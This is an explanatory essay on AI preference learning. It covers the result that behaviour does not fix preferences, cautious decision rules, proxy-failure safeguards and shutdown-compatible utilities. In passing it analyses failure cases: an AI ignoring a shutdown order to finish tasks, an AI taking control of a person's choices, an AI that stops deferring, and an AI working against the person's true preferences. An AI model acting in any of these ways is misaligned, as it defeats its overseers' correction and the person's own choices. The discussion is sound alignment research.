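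The theorem is so easy to prove because it allows every conceivable planner, including absurd ones. A Bayesian would object that the absurd planners should have low prior probability. But the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. Without a prior P(p) over planners, this quantity is undefined, and observing the person cannot supply the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

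### Does simplicity favour the right explanation?

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

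No compatible pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. That step takes only one short instruction, so a very short description of the pair would give a very short program for the policy.

Going the other way, a few lines of code turn the policy into any of three pairs they call degenerate:

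- the indifferent planner, which always returns the policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else
- the same greedy planner and reward function with both signs reversed

Each of these pairs is only slightly longer than the policy, so each is among the simplest compatible pairs. But none is a useful guide to what the person wants. Under the first, she has no preferences. Under the second, all her mistakes are exactly what she wanted, and under the third, everything she does is a mistake.

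The argument about signs applies to sensible pairs too. For a planner p, the planner −p does with any reward function R what p does with −R. So −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so a reasonable account of Ana's preferences and its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

Even if the two pairs are nearly the same length, the prior can favour the reasonable one. If the opposite pair is 10 bits longer, the prior favours the reasonable pair by about 1,000 to 1. An AI that considered only these two would then act correctly. Odds of 3 to 2 would be enough, because the expected reward would be 0.6R − 0.4R = 0.2R, which leads to the same choices as R. But the proof does not show which pair is shorter. If the opposite pair is shorter, the AI will work against her, and no observation of her behaviour will change the odds.

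The results also depend on the programming language. In some languages, the reasonable pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take only a few bits. Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Choosing a language in which the right pair is short would also amount to specifying the answer by hand.

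Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the ambiguity. The indifferent planner takes hardly longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner looks slower because it checks every action against the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a small addition to the code avoids the extra checks if the planner can read the reward function's program. Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. A rule requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest could get round it.

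### Is the reasonable explanation too complex?

A simplicity prior favours a degenerate pair only if the reasonable pair is longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for Ana's policy has 1,000,000 bits and a degenerate pair needs 50 more. If the reasonable pair needs 500 more bits than the shortest program, the prior favours the degenerate pair by a factor of 2⁴⁵⁰. If the reasonable pair is itself the shortest way to produce the policy, the prior favours the reasonable pair by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

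Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable pair is longer, but they call this a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions of rationality on which judgements vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person. They conclude that the pair contains a lot of information that the policy does not. They add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

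In 2019 a critic replied that none of this shows that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Every degenerate pair includes a program for the policy. If the shortest such program applies Ana's biased planner to her actual preferences, then each degenerate pair contains the reasonable pair plus something extra. Human behaviour is complicated, so the reasonable pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce it. Containing more information than the policy does not make the reasonable pair longer than the degenerate ones, because any program that produces the policy includes details that the policy leaves open.

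The critic also argued that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from using Occam's razor. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. A degenerate alternative has empty initial conditions and a single law that specifies exactly which events happen, and one can build it from the correct theory with little extra length.

Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to learning Ana's policy, and that simplicity may well be enough for that. Splitting the policy into preferences and rationality is a further step. The critic answered that physicists need a similar split to say what would have happened under different conditions. Another participant pointed out that the same physical laws apply to many situations, so physicists can compare many inputs and outputs, whereas an AI sees Ana's planner applied to only one reward function.

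Armstrong also compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into both the policy and a detailed map of Ana's biases should be larger than one that unpacks into the policy alone, unless the map can be derived simply from the policy. The critic objected that this assumes the point in dispute, since the shortest program for the policy might already contain the map. Armstrong agreed that this was possible but considered the long failure to find a simple derivation evidence against it.

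That evidence is weak, because nobody has found the shortest program for a human policy either. The critic's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that simplicity must fail, but it does not show that simplicity works. Simplicity would work only if the shortest account of human behaviour divided neatly into goals and a method for pursuing them. One commenter said they would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise. The critic also doubted that simplicity is enough. They expected a good theory of the brain to have many components, and expected people to argue about which ones an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

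### Doing better than the person

The difficulty does not depend on any measure of complexity. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano considers an AI that infers a user's preferences from what the user says and does, then acts on them. In the "easy" version of the problem, the AI has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. Even then, it has to find a better policy than the one it is learning from.

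To book better holidays than Ana would, the assistant must know which of her choices were mistakes. The case of Bob the smoker showed that a model can predict a person's choices perfectly without showing which were mistakes. This problem matters less for an AI that only imitates people. The indifferent planner with zero reward is adequate for that purpose, because it predicts everything the person does.

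### Are preferences facts about a person?

An AI could know everything about Ana's behaviour and still not know whether she likes the mountains. Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that this is because "Ana has these preferences" is an interpretation of her, not a fact about the world. People interpret one another in similar ways because they share a capacity for empathy, so the interpretation feels like an observation. An AI without that capacity could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks it would not be wrong.

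A reader called Veedrac objected that whether Ana prefers happiness to agony is not a matter of interpretation, even though many reward functions are possible for her. Veedrac compared this to temperature. Some things really are hotter than others, even though a temperature scale can give hotter things either higher or lower numbers and a simplicity prior hardly favors one scale over the other. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would see any specific set of preferences in people. He thought it was enough that people can define their preferences, to some extent, through empathy and self-reflection.

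Veedrac's objection limits what the theorems can establish. They concern policies, so they show that behaviour does not determine preferences, but leave open whether something else about Ana does. An AI could examine her brain as well as her choices, but it would then need to know which brain processes count as liking something.

### Adding a normative assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which it cannot get from observation. For example, a designer could stipulate that a trip was a mistake if Ana calmly says she regrets it. If she goes to the mountains and later says she is glad she went, this rule excludes the anti-rational explanation in the table.

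Her statement could not do this without the rule. A commenter in the 2019 discussion suggested that remarks such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising" are ordinary evidence that rules out degenerate pairs. Armstrong replied that speaking is also behaviour. The policy already includes everything Ana would say, and an indifferent planner reproduces both her words and her bookings. The AI can learn about her preferences from her words only if it assumes they are sincere and knows what they refer to.

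Assumptions can also be about how a person makes decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants to win money and is relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Both reward functions explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

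If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find that she calls when an estimate based on the cards puts her chance of winning above 50%, which would suggest that she wants the money. If she instead calls when an estimate based on Bob's behaviour puts her chance below 50%, she seems to want Bob to win. But the procedure shows what she wants only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A human brain has no such labels, so an AI would need further assumptions to interpret it.

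Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a pushy advertisement leads Ana to book a cruise. In one compatible pair, Ana is rational and wants cruises whenever she has seen the advertisement. In another, her tastes have not changed, but the advertisement has overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a reward function as putting a person in a situation where her behaviour scores poorly on that function. By this definition, the advertisement manipulates Ana only under the second pair.

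Under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, if Ana is not fully rational, leaving her to make her own mistakes also counts as overriding her reward function, and an AI could do better by taking control of her choices. They note that their model does not yet capture self-determination. A designer who values it would have to add another assumption.

How many assumptions an AI needs is an open question. Armstrong said in the 2019 discussion that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would take their place. A designer who excluded all of those would in effect have written out the right pair by hand. The paper is more hopeful. It argues that because people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. If those assumptions are few and simple, an AI could learn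 the rest from data. In one early attempt, which the paper describes as promising, a flexible planner starts out close to noisy rationality and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. That starting point is itself a normative assumption, because it treats people as mostly getting what they want.

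## How can the AI decide when no single prior is justified?

A designer who has chosen a human model and a list of candidate preferences may still have no good reason to favor one prior over another. She can pick a prior anyway, or give the assistant a decision rule that needs only a range of priors or no prior.

The choice of rule matters most when the compromise is poor. Suppose the flexible ticket is worth 4 instead of 6 to either kind of Ana. At p = 0.5 each trip has an expected utility of 5, so an assistant that maximises expected utility picks one of the trips over the flexible ticket, as it would at any other prior.

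### Four decision rules

The reasoning so far has used expected utility under one chosen prior. Three more cautious rules are common in decision theory:

- Worst case over candidates: for each booking, find the lowest score that any candidate gives it, then take the booking whose lowest score is highest.
- Worst case over a set of priors: for each booking, find its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set, then take the booking for which this is highest.
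- Smallest maximum regret: for each booking and candidate, work out how far the booking falls short of that candidate's favourite, then take the booking whose largest shortfall is smallest.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the rule with a set of priors. The rule allows for the behaviour Ellsberg had described, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones.

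The table applies all four rules to Ana's holiday. The set of priors contains every p from 0.3 to 0.8.

| What the assistant compares | Mountain trip | Sea trip | Flexible ticket | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at p = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Either trip |
| Lowest score from any candidate | 0 | 0 | 4 | Flexible ticket |
| Lowest expected utility in the set | 3 | 2 | 4 | Flexible ticket |
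| Largest regret | 10 | 10 | 6 | Flexible ticket |

In the third row, the assistant judges the mountain trip at p = 0.3 and the sea trip at p = 0.8, because those are the least favourable priors for each trip. No single prior would make the assistant buy the ticket. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one prior, and the same as the worst case over candidates when the set contains every p from 0 to 1.

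These results assume that the assistant must pick one booking. If it can choose between the two trips by tossing a coin, the expected utility is 5 for either kind of Ana, and tossing the coin ranks above buying the ticket under all three cautious rules. But once the coin lands on "mountains", the lowest expected utility of that trip is 3 again and the assistant would rather buy the ticket, so it benefits from the coin only if it can commit to the result.

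### A far-fetched candidate

We can add a third candidate in which Ana hates all holidays, but flexible tickets slightly more than the rest. It scores the two trips −100 each and the ticket −101.

| What the assistant compares | Mountain trip | Sea trip | Flexible ticket | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score from any candidate | −100 | −100 | −101 | Either trip |
| Largest regret | 10 | 10 | 6 | Flexible ticket |

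An assistant that decides by the worst case over candidates drops the ticket. It gives up a guaranteed 4 points under both plausible candidates to gain 1 point under the far-fetched one. It would do so even if the far-fetched candidate had a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, because the rule ignores probabilities.

The new candidate has this influence only because its scores are so low. If we add 200 to each score, they become 100, 100 and 99. The candidate still has the same preferences, but it no longer sets the worst case, and the assistant buys the ticket. This is a serious defect, because the zero point of a utility function is as arbitrary as its unit. Expected utility and regret don't have this defect, since adding a constant to one candidate's scores doesn't change the differences between bookings. All four rules still need a normalisation to fix the units.

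A set of priors can limit the far-fetched candidate's effect on the decision. Suppose every prior in the set gives that candidate a probability of at most ε, and the odds between the other two candidates vary as before. The mountain trip's lowest expected utility is 3(1 − ε) − 100ε, and the ticket's is 4(1 − ε) − 101ε. The ticket's is higher by 1 − 2ε, so the assistant keeps buying it unless ε is at least one half.

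The regret rule has a different weakness, because its choice depends on options that the assistant would never pick. If we leave out the far-fetched candidate and add a glacier trek worth 15 to a mountain lover and −10 to a sea lover, the largest regrets become 10 for the mountain trip, 15 for the sea trip, 11 for the ticket and 20 for the trek. Adding the trek makes the assistant switch from the ticket to the mountain trip, even though it would not book the trek itself. Under the other three rules, adding the trek does not change the choice.

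### The half-regret bound

Caution can achieve little if the AI knows nothing at all. A completely ignorant agent risks at least half the maximum possible regret whatever its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann used this bound, which comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). Everitt and colleagues study agents that may observe false rewards, for instance because a sensor error shows the maximum reward in a state whose true reward is small.

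A simple version of the argument uses two opposite candidates. The original mountain lover scored the mountains 10, the sea 0 and the ticket 6. A completely ignorant assistant must also consider her exact opposite, who scores them 0, 10 and 4. The ticket has a regret of 4 under the first candidate and 6 under the second. For any booking, the two regrets add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. Tossing a coin between the two trips gives an expected regret of 5 under both candidates, which is the lowest possible worst case.

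In the original holiday problem, the ticket's largest regret was 4. It could be below half the maximum because the assistant was not completely ignorant. Both of its candidates gave the ticket 6. A cautious rule is therefore useful mostly because the designer has already ruled out other candidates.

Everitt and colleagues find that richer data, such as the demonstrations used in inverse reinforcement learning, can sometimes remove the problem entirely if the false rewards come from systematic sensor errors. They also find that randomising the agent's choices, so that it optimises less hard, partly helps under some assumptions.

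### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Designers usually know something, because they have written down a reward function that worked in the situations they had in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this stated reward as evidence about the true one. The method needs the stated reward, the decision problem it was written for, and a set of possible true reward functions. Its main assumption, as summarised in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that designers are likely to choose a stated reward if it leads to behaviour with high true utility in the training environment. This resembles the Boltzmann model of Ana's weekend, except that the options are reward functions.

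Suppose Ana wrote a formula for scoring trips after looking at a list of daytime trips. A new list has an overnight trip that scores 8 on her formula and a daytime trip that scores 6. Travelling at night might add 6 to a trip's true value to Ana, subtract 6 or make no difference, and the assistant's prior gives these equal probability. The old list had no overnight trips, so the formula suited it equally well in all three cases. The assistant therefore can't learn anything about night travel from Ana's choice of formula.

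The overnight trip could be worth 2, 8 or 14, an average of 8. An assistant that maximises expected utility books it, just as it would if it trusted the formula completely. An assistant that looks at the worst case compares the overnight trip's 2 with the daytime trip's 6 and books the daytime trip. The inference shows where the formula gives no guidance, but the planning rule is what makes the assistant cautious. *Inverse Reward Design* combines the inference with a cautious planning rule to reduce side effects and the exploitation of errors in the reward function.

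*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously with reward functions sampled from the posterior. The agent can take the worst case separately in each state or over a whole course of action, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose one reward function assigns 3 to the first day of a trip and 1 to the second, while another assigns 1 and 3. The worst case for the whole trip is 4, because both functions give that total, but taking the worst case day by day gives only 2.

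The assistant can also compare each option's reward with that of a baseline. This removes the arbitrary zero point, so a candidate that scores everything near −100 no longer dominates. But a baseline that is also an available option has an advantage, because it always scores 0 and the assistant departs from it only for an option that is better under every candidate. In the example with three candidates, the assistant buys the ticket when the ticket is the baseline, but books the mountain trip when the trip is.

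Inverse reward design still needs a prior over the possible true rewards. If that prior had given no weight to the possibility that night travel matters, the assistant would have booked the overnight trip under any of these rules.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prior with a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The expected reward is then a linear function of these frequencies, and the disagreement between two reward functions is an angle, from 0° if they rank all policies alike to 180° if they rank them in opposite orders. The designer supplies only θ, the largest angle she thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward.

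Suppose training moves the agent from policy A to policy B. Some reward function within the angle θ counts this as a loss exactly when

(proxy gain from A to B) / (distance from A to B) < sin θ · (size of the proxy)

The size of the proxy is the fastest rate at which it can rise. If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training should stop once the proxy rises at less than half that rate.

At first, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises any true reward less than 90° from it. Training eventually reaches the boundary of the possible policies and has to turn along it. If the boundary runs at 50° to the proxy, the proxy still rises at 64% of its fastest rate, and training can continue. If it runs at 70°, the rate falls to 34%. A true reward 30° from the proxy on the far side would then be 100° from the direction of travel, so it would fall.

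Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Stopping early prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. When the method stops, typically only one of the possible reward functions is about to fall, and most of the others would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping mainly for cases where avoiding the fall is essential.

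Early stopping picks the best policy along one path of training. The same paper also derives an objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies. The objective rewards the part of the agent's behaviour that lies along the proxy's direction and subtracts tan θ times the part at right angles to it. A larger θ means the designer trusts the proxy less, so the agent loses more by doing things whose value the proxy doesn't settle.

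The guarantee depends on how the designer sets θ. If she sets it too high, the agent only loses some reward, but if she sets it too low, the result can be as bad as with no precaution. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward where those are available.

### Soft optimisation

An AI can also limit its optimisation by choosing at random among good options. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) builds on the quantiliser. This agent takes policies from a base distribution, such as a model of what people would ordinarily do, ranks them by a proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

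Sampling from the top fraction q makes any policy at most 1/q times as likely as before. If the proxy's average error over ordinary policies is at most k, its average error over the chosen fraction is therefore at most k/q. The agent can count on a true value of at least

(average proxy score of the top fraction q) − k/q

Suppose Ana's travel agency makes thousands of ordinary plans, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. The top fraction q of these plans has an average score of 10 − 5q, and the guarantee is highest when q = √(k/5).

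| Average error k | Best q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 9 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

A more reliable proxy justifies harder optimisation. Picking the plan with the highest score has no useful guarantee, because all of the error might be in that plan. Gillen credits Jessica Taylor with an earlier proof that quantilisers are optimal when the AI knows only a bound on the average error. His own version uses a bound on how well a learned distribution over utility functions fits the true one. The best policy then sometimes differs slightly from a quantiliser, because it leaves out the highest-scoring options if their estimates are too noisy.

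The designer can estimate such a bound by testing the proxy on data held back from training, whereas she would have to guess a prior. But the test covers only ordinary policies like those in the data. Gillen also concedes that quantilisers may build successors that maximise without restraint, and that people will be tempted to raise the level of optimisation. A commenter objected more generally that almost every way of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some worst-case problem, so a designer who proves this about a method must still show that the problem is the one she wants solved.

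### Can a Bayesian be cautious enough?

Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that any good reason for taking a minimum over utility functions can become part of an ordinary Bayesian average. If people fear that the average will sacrifice something important, they should estimate how bad that would be and what they would give up to avoid it, then include those estimates in the candidate utility functions.

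His example separates variables that may be valuable in themselves, such as happiness, from variables that may be necessary for anything else to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds. Suppose the AI lists a trillion trillion variables in the second group, but only one is actually necessary and the AI cannot tell which. A Bayesian AI can risk one of them for a large enough benefit, but an AI that takes the minimum must behave as if all of them were necessary. If one is already negative, this AI will give up almost everything of value for a tiny chance of fixing that variable. There is no limit to what it may give up, and the assistant that dropped Ana's ticket made the same mistake on a smaller scale.

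Armstrong accepts that a minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at describing their own preferences, but he thinks its known failures outweigh this. He also warns that his averaging fails if the list omits a variable or puts it in the wrong group.

A theorem from game theory supports him in part. If an AI can randomise, a choice that is best in the worst case over a convex set of priors is also a best choice under some single prior in that set. For Ana, this prior is p = 0.5, at which the coin toss and both trips are worth 5. This fails when the assistant cannot randomise, because it then buys a ticket that is not a best choice under any single prior.

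A commenter objected that the unknown variables might be like landmines that an opponent has placed where they will do the most damage. The worst case would then be a reasonable prediction. A powerful search for high proxy scores can have a similar effect, even though Ana is not her assistant's opponent, because the search tends to select options whose scores are too high.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong's earlier posts, withdraws its writer's previous claim that Bayesian reasoning corrects for this overestimation, and says that such reasoning corrects for it only partly. The correction requires a prior that describes the errors properly, and a designer doesn't have one when no single prior is justified.

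### Incomplete preferences and lexical priorities

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) accept a single prior but reject a single precise utility function for the person. Their example is an employee of an online shop who has to decide on a customer's request for a refund. She can refund immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back so that the shop can inspect it. The result depends on what the item cost, whether it is faulty and whether the customer is telling the truth. An AI learns her preferences from her past choices and may then act, do nothing or defer to her.

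Benavoli and colleagues prove that an AI that learns from a record of preferences never gains by deferring to the employee if it is certain of her utilities and she makes mistakes. The same is true in the off-switch game. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, an AI that used a single best estimate never deferred.

The next premise is that she finds some options incomparable. Suppose an immediate refund scores 8 for customer goodwill and 2 for the shop's finances, while an inspection scores 4 and 7. If forced to choose, she may weigh the two considerations, and the weights may vary from day to day. She picks the refund when goodwill gets more than 5/9 of the weight and the inspection when it gets less. The AI sees her reverse her choices and treats her as error-prone, although she is rational by each standard. If it is also certain of her utilities, it stops deferring to her.

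Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people must be able to say they cannot compare two options. The AI then learns several utility functions for one person, and ranks one option above another only if the first does better on all of them. Under this rule, no other action beats deferring to a rational employee. Benavoli and colleagues also criticise the usual way of training language models on human ratings because it forces raters to pick a winner.

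This step doesn't fully prove the claim in the paper's title. It shows that forced choices are harmful when the AI has no uncertainty, but an uncertain AI might keep deferring even if it mistook incomparability for noise. In the model, the remedy also leaves the AI undecided when neither option is better on every utility function.

The last premise is that the AI should never block a shutdown the person has ordered or cause one she hasn't, and that her preferences about tasks should be independent of her preferences about shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues show that total utility is then the sum of a shutdown part and a task part, and that the shutdown part must depend on what she ordered.

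A designer could try to meet these demands with a bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth up to 10, the AI obeys when it has one task left, but with eleven left it can gain up to 110 by ignoring the order and finishing them. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 8 equals infinity plus 3, so the AI would have no reason to prefer a task worth 8 to one worth 3.

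They therefore propose a lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The AI first compares options by obedience to the shutdown order and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, meaning no amount of the lower good can make up for a loss of the higher one.

Strict priorities work badly under uncertainty. As Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge, an AI that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive a car, since every journey risks a fatal accident. They think a shutdown order is clear enough to avoid this problem, and in their model the AI knows whether an action obeys the order. If it knew only the probability that each action obeys, and ranked actions first by that probability, it would sacrifice any amount of useful work to raise the probability from 99.9999% to 99.99999%.

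They also answer the criticism that an AI without enough information should use sets of probabilities. They reply that an AI can apply ordinary Bayesian learning with one prior to a person whose own preferences are incomplete. That is correct, but it doesn't help a designer who cannot justify the prior. Their model assumes that both players know all of its parameters from the start.

Two of the choice rules that they describe for several utility functions also work for a set of priors. The first rejects an option only if another is better under every prior. With p anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 and the ticket worth 4, this rule keeps all three of Ana's bookings. The second keeps only options that are best under at least one prior. It keeps both trips and rejects the ticket, which the worst-case rule would choose. Under either rule, more than one booking remains, so the assistant still needs to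 ask Ana or find another way to choose.

### Refusing free information

Bayesians object that an agent with a set of priors may give something up to avoid learning something. Under Good's theorem, free evidence never hurts, but London and Mohseni's conditions for the theorem include a single prior. Ana's holiday shows why that condition is needed.

Suppose the assistant is confident that p = 0.5 and the ticket is worth 4. It can hear for free which trip a friend of Ana's thinks Ana would prefer. The friend is right with some probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and the assistant has no basis for narrowing that range.

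| What the assistant hears | Range of p afterwards | Lowest expected utility: mountains, sea, ticket | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 5, 5, 4 | Either trip |
| "Mountains" | 0.3 to 0.8 | 3, 2, 4 | Flexible ticket |
| "Sea" | 0.2 to 0.7 | 2, 3, 4 | Flexible ticket |

Whatever the friend says, the assistant's range of priors widens and the assistant buys the ticket. The assistant can foresee this, so it values listening at 4, compared with 5 for not listening. It would therefore give up as much as 1 point to avoid hearing the friend's opinion.

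Defenders of sets of priors can answer that the assistant should choose a complete plan before it listens. The plan "book the mountains whatever the friend says" is worth 5, so listening does no harm if the assistant keeps to the plan. As with the coin toss, the drawback is that after hearing the friend, the assistant has to make a booking that its own rule now ranks below the ticket.

The other Bayesian objection is that somebody has to choose the set of priors. If p can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.8, the lowest expected utility of the mountain trip is 3.5, and the assistant buys the ticket. Raising the lower end of the range to 0.45 raises that utility to 4.5, and the assistant books the mountains instead. A range is easier to defend than a single number because it is a weaker claim, but a designer who cannot choose between 0.35 and 0.45 as a prior will find it just as hard to choose between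 them as the lower end of a range. If she assigns probabilities to the possible ranges and to the priors within them, then averages, she ends up with a single prior again.

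## What if the person has no single utility function?

The decision rules so far assume that Ana has a single utility function, even if the assistant doesn't know which one. She may not have one, though. Suppose she prefers the mountain trip to the flexible ticket by 6 points, the ticket to the sea trip by 1, and the sea trip to the mountain trip by 3. No set of scores fits these preferences, because each booking would have to score higher than itself. If the assistant then gives "mountain lover" a probability of 0.5, there is no fact for that probability to describe, just as when a taste is unsettled.

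To book anything, the assistant needs a rule for turning the three preferences into one set of scores. Two reasonable rules give different results. One picks the scores that minimize the sum of the squared mismatches between the score gaps and the stated preferences. The other first multiplies each squared mismatch by the strength of the preference, so strong preferences count more. The table sets the ticket's score at 0.

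| Rule | Mountain trip | Sea trip | Flexible ticket | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mismatches count equally | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0 | Mountain trip |
| Mismatches count by strength | 4.9 | 5.7 | 0 | Sea trip |

The choice of rule determines the booking here, as the choice of prior did earlier. But while enough evidence about Ana could correct a bad prior, more evidence about her preferences wouldn't help us choose between the rules, because both already take all of her preferences into account.

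Preferences can also be incomplete. If Ana is indifferent between two trips, adding a free breakfast to one should make her prefer it. But if the trips are good in such different ways that she cannot rank them, she may still be unable to rank them with the breakfast included. No utility function can represent this second case, because any two scores are either equal, which means she is indifferent, or unequal, which means she prefers one trip.

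### Combining partial preferences

In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong builds a single utility function for an agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. The agent is a robot that sorts blue eggs (bleggs) and red cubes (rubes), which a conveyor belt carries out of the room unless the robot picks them up. Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left the robot with many partial preferences. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes partial preferences as simple statements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time.

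Each partial preference has a weight, given as an average with a standard deviation because the robot's answers vary with the phrasing of the question. The robot's preferences about bleggs are weaker, so their weights are 3 lower, with a minimum of 0. The exception is the last preference in the table, which covers both kinds of object.

| Partial preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
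|---|---|---|
| The right bin is better than the wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| The right bin is better than the floor | 12 | 9 |
| The floor is better than the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| The floor is better than the belt | 2 | 0 |
| Each place on the belt is better than the next one to the right | 1 | 1 |

The weights for rubes are inconsistent. If the right bin is 12 better than the floor and the floor is 12 better than the wrong bin, the right bin should be 24 better than the wrong bin. The robot gives this difference a weight of 20 instead.

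Armstrong had first tried adding up the partial preferences. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains why this fails. An outcome gains points each time it wins a comparison, so one that beats many weak rivals can overtake another that beats it directly. The replacement is the second rule from Ana's example. It chooses the utility function U that minimises

Σ w · (w − gap)²

where w is the weight of a partial preference and the gap is how much higher U scores the preferred outcome. The weight appears twice because it measures both how much better one outcome is and how much it matters to respect that preference. The post acknowledges that these could come apart in other agents, but says that in humans they generally seem to go together.

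Suppose the robot scores x for a rube in the right bin, 0 for one on the floor and −x for one in the wrong bin. The rule then chooses x to minimise 20(20 − 2x)² + 24(12 − x)², which gives x = 10.46. The same calculation for bleggs gives x = 8.60.

The belt produces a stranger result, in which a blegg that has just entered the room scores higher than one on the floor, although the robot never expressed such a preference. This comes entirely from the convention for filling gaps. The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor, so nothing links the scores of these two groups of outcomes, and the rule gives them the same average, here 0. The four places on the belt and the exit then score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for a blegg. Armstrong points out that common sense would give 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4.

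### Preferences about preferences

The robot also has meta-preferences, which are preferences about its preferences. They change the weights before the rule combines them. One, with a weight of 1, is that rubes and bleggs should be treated symmetrically. It moves each bin weight 1 point towards its counterpart, so 20 and 17 become 19 and 18. Another, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It lowers the weights of the two belt preferences from 2 and 1 to zero.

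Recalculating gives about 9.84 for a correctly sorted rube and 9.22 for a blegg. The odd belt scores disappear, but only because the belt preferences were weak. If the preference for places further left had started at 3, it would have kept a weight of 1, and the blegg scores would have stayed as odd as before.

A meta-preference can also be about how preferences are combined. Armstrong gives the robot a meta-preference for reducing each weight by its standard deviation, so that less consistent preferences count for less. The reduction lowers the scores to 9 and 8.40. The final utility function depends on how this meta-preference's weight compares with a default weight for the standard method. The designer has to choose that default because nothing in the robot determines it.

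The robot's answers can also depend on when someone asks. Suppose a second robot is sorting objects in the same room. Before sorting starts, the first robot cares equally about points earned by either robot. Partway through, it wants to have earned at least as many as the second. Armstrong represents this later attitude as a smoothed version of whichever is smaller, twice the first robot's points or the total for both robots. If the first robot has 10 points and the second has 30, the earlier attitude gives a value of 40 and the later one about 20. Another point for the second robot would add 1 to the earlier attitude's value but almost nothing to the later one's. Armstrong lets a meta-preference decide which attitude counts, or uses a default if the robot has no such meta-preference.

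A commenter questioned the weights. People answering surveys have trouble using a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and they may not know it. The commenter wanted a model of the human that could learn about such errors from other kinds of data.

### Objects the robot has never seen

Purple cubes and purple eggs later appear on the belt, and Armstrong gives three ways to extend the utility function to them. The robot could ignore them, which requires a sharp boundary between a purple cube and a slightly purple rube. It could treat each as partly a rube or a blegg and scale the reward accordingly. Or it could put purple cubes and purple eggs in two spare bins between the original ones. All three extensions agree on every object the robot has already sorted, so its past preferences don't determine which one to use.

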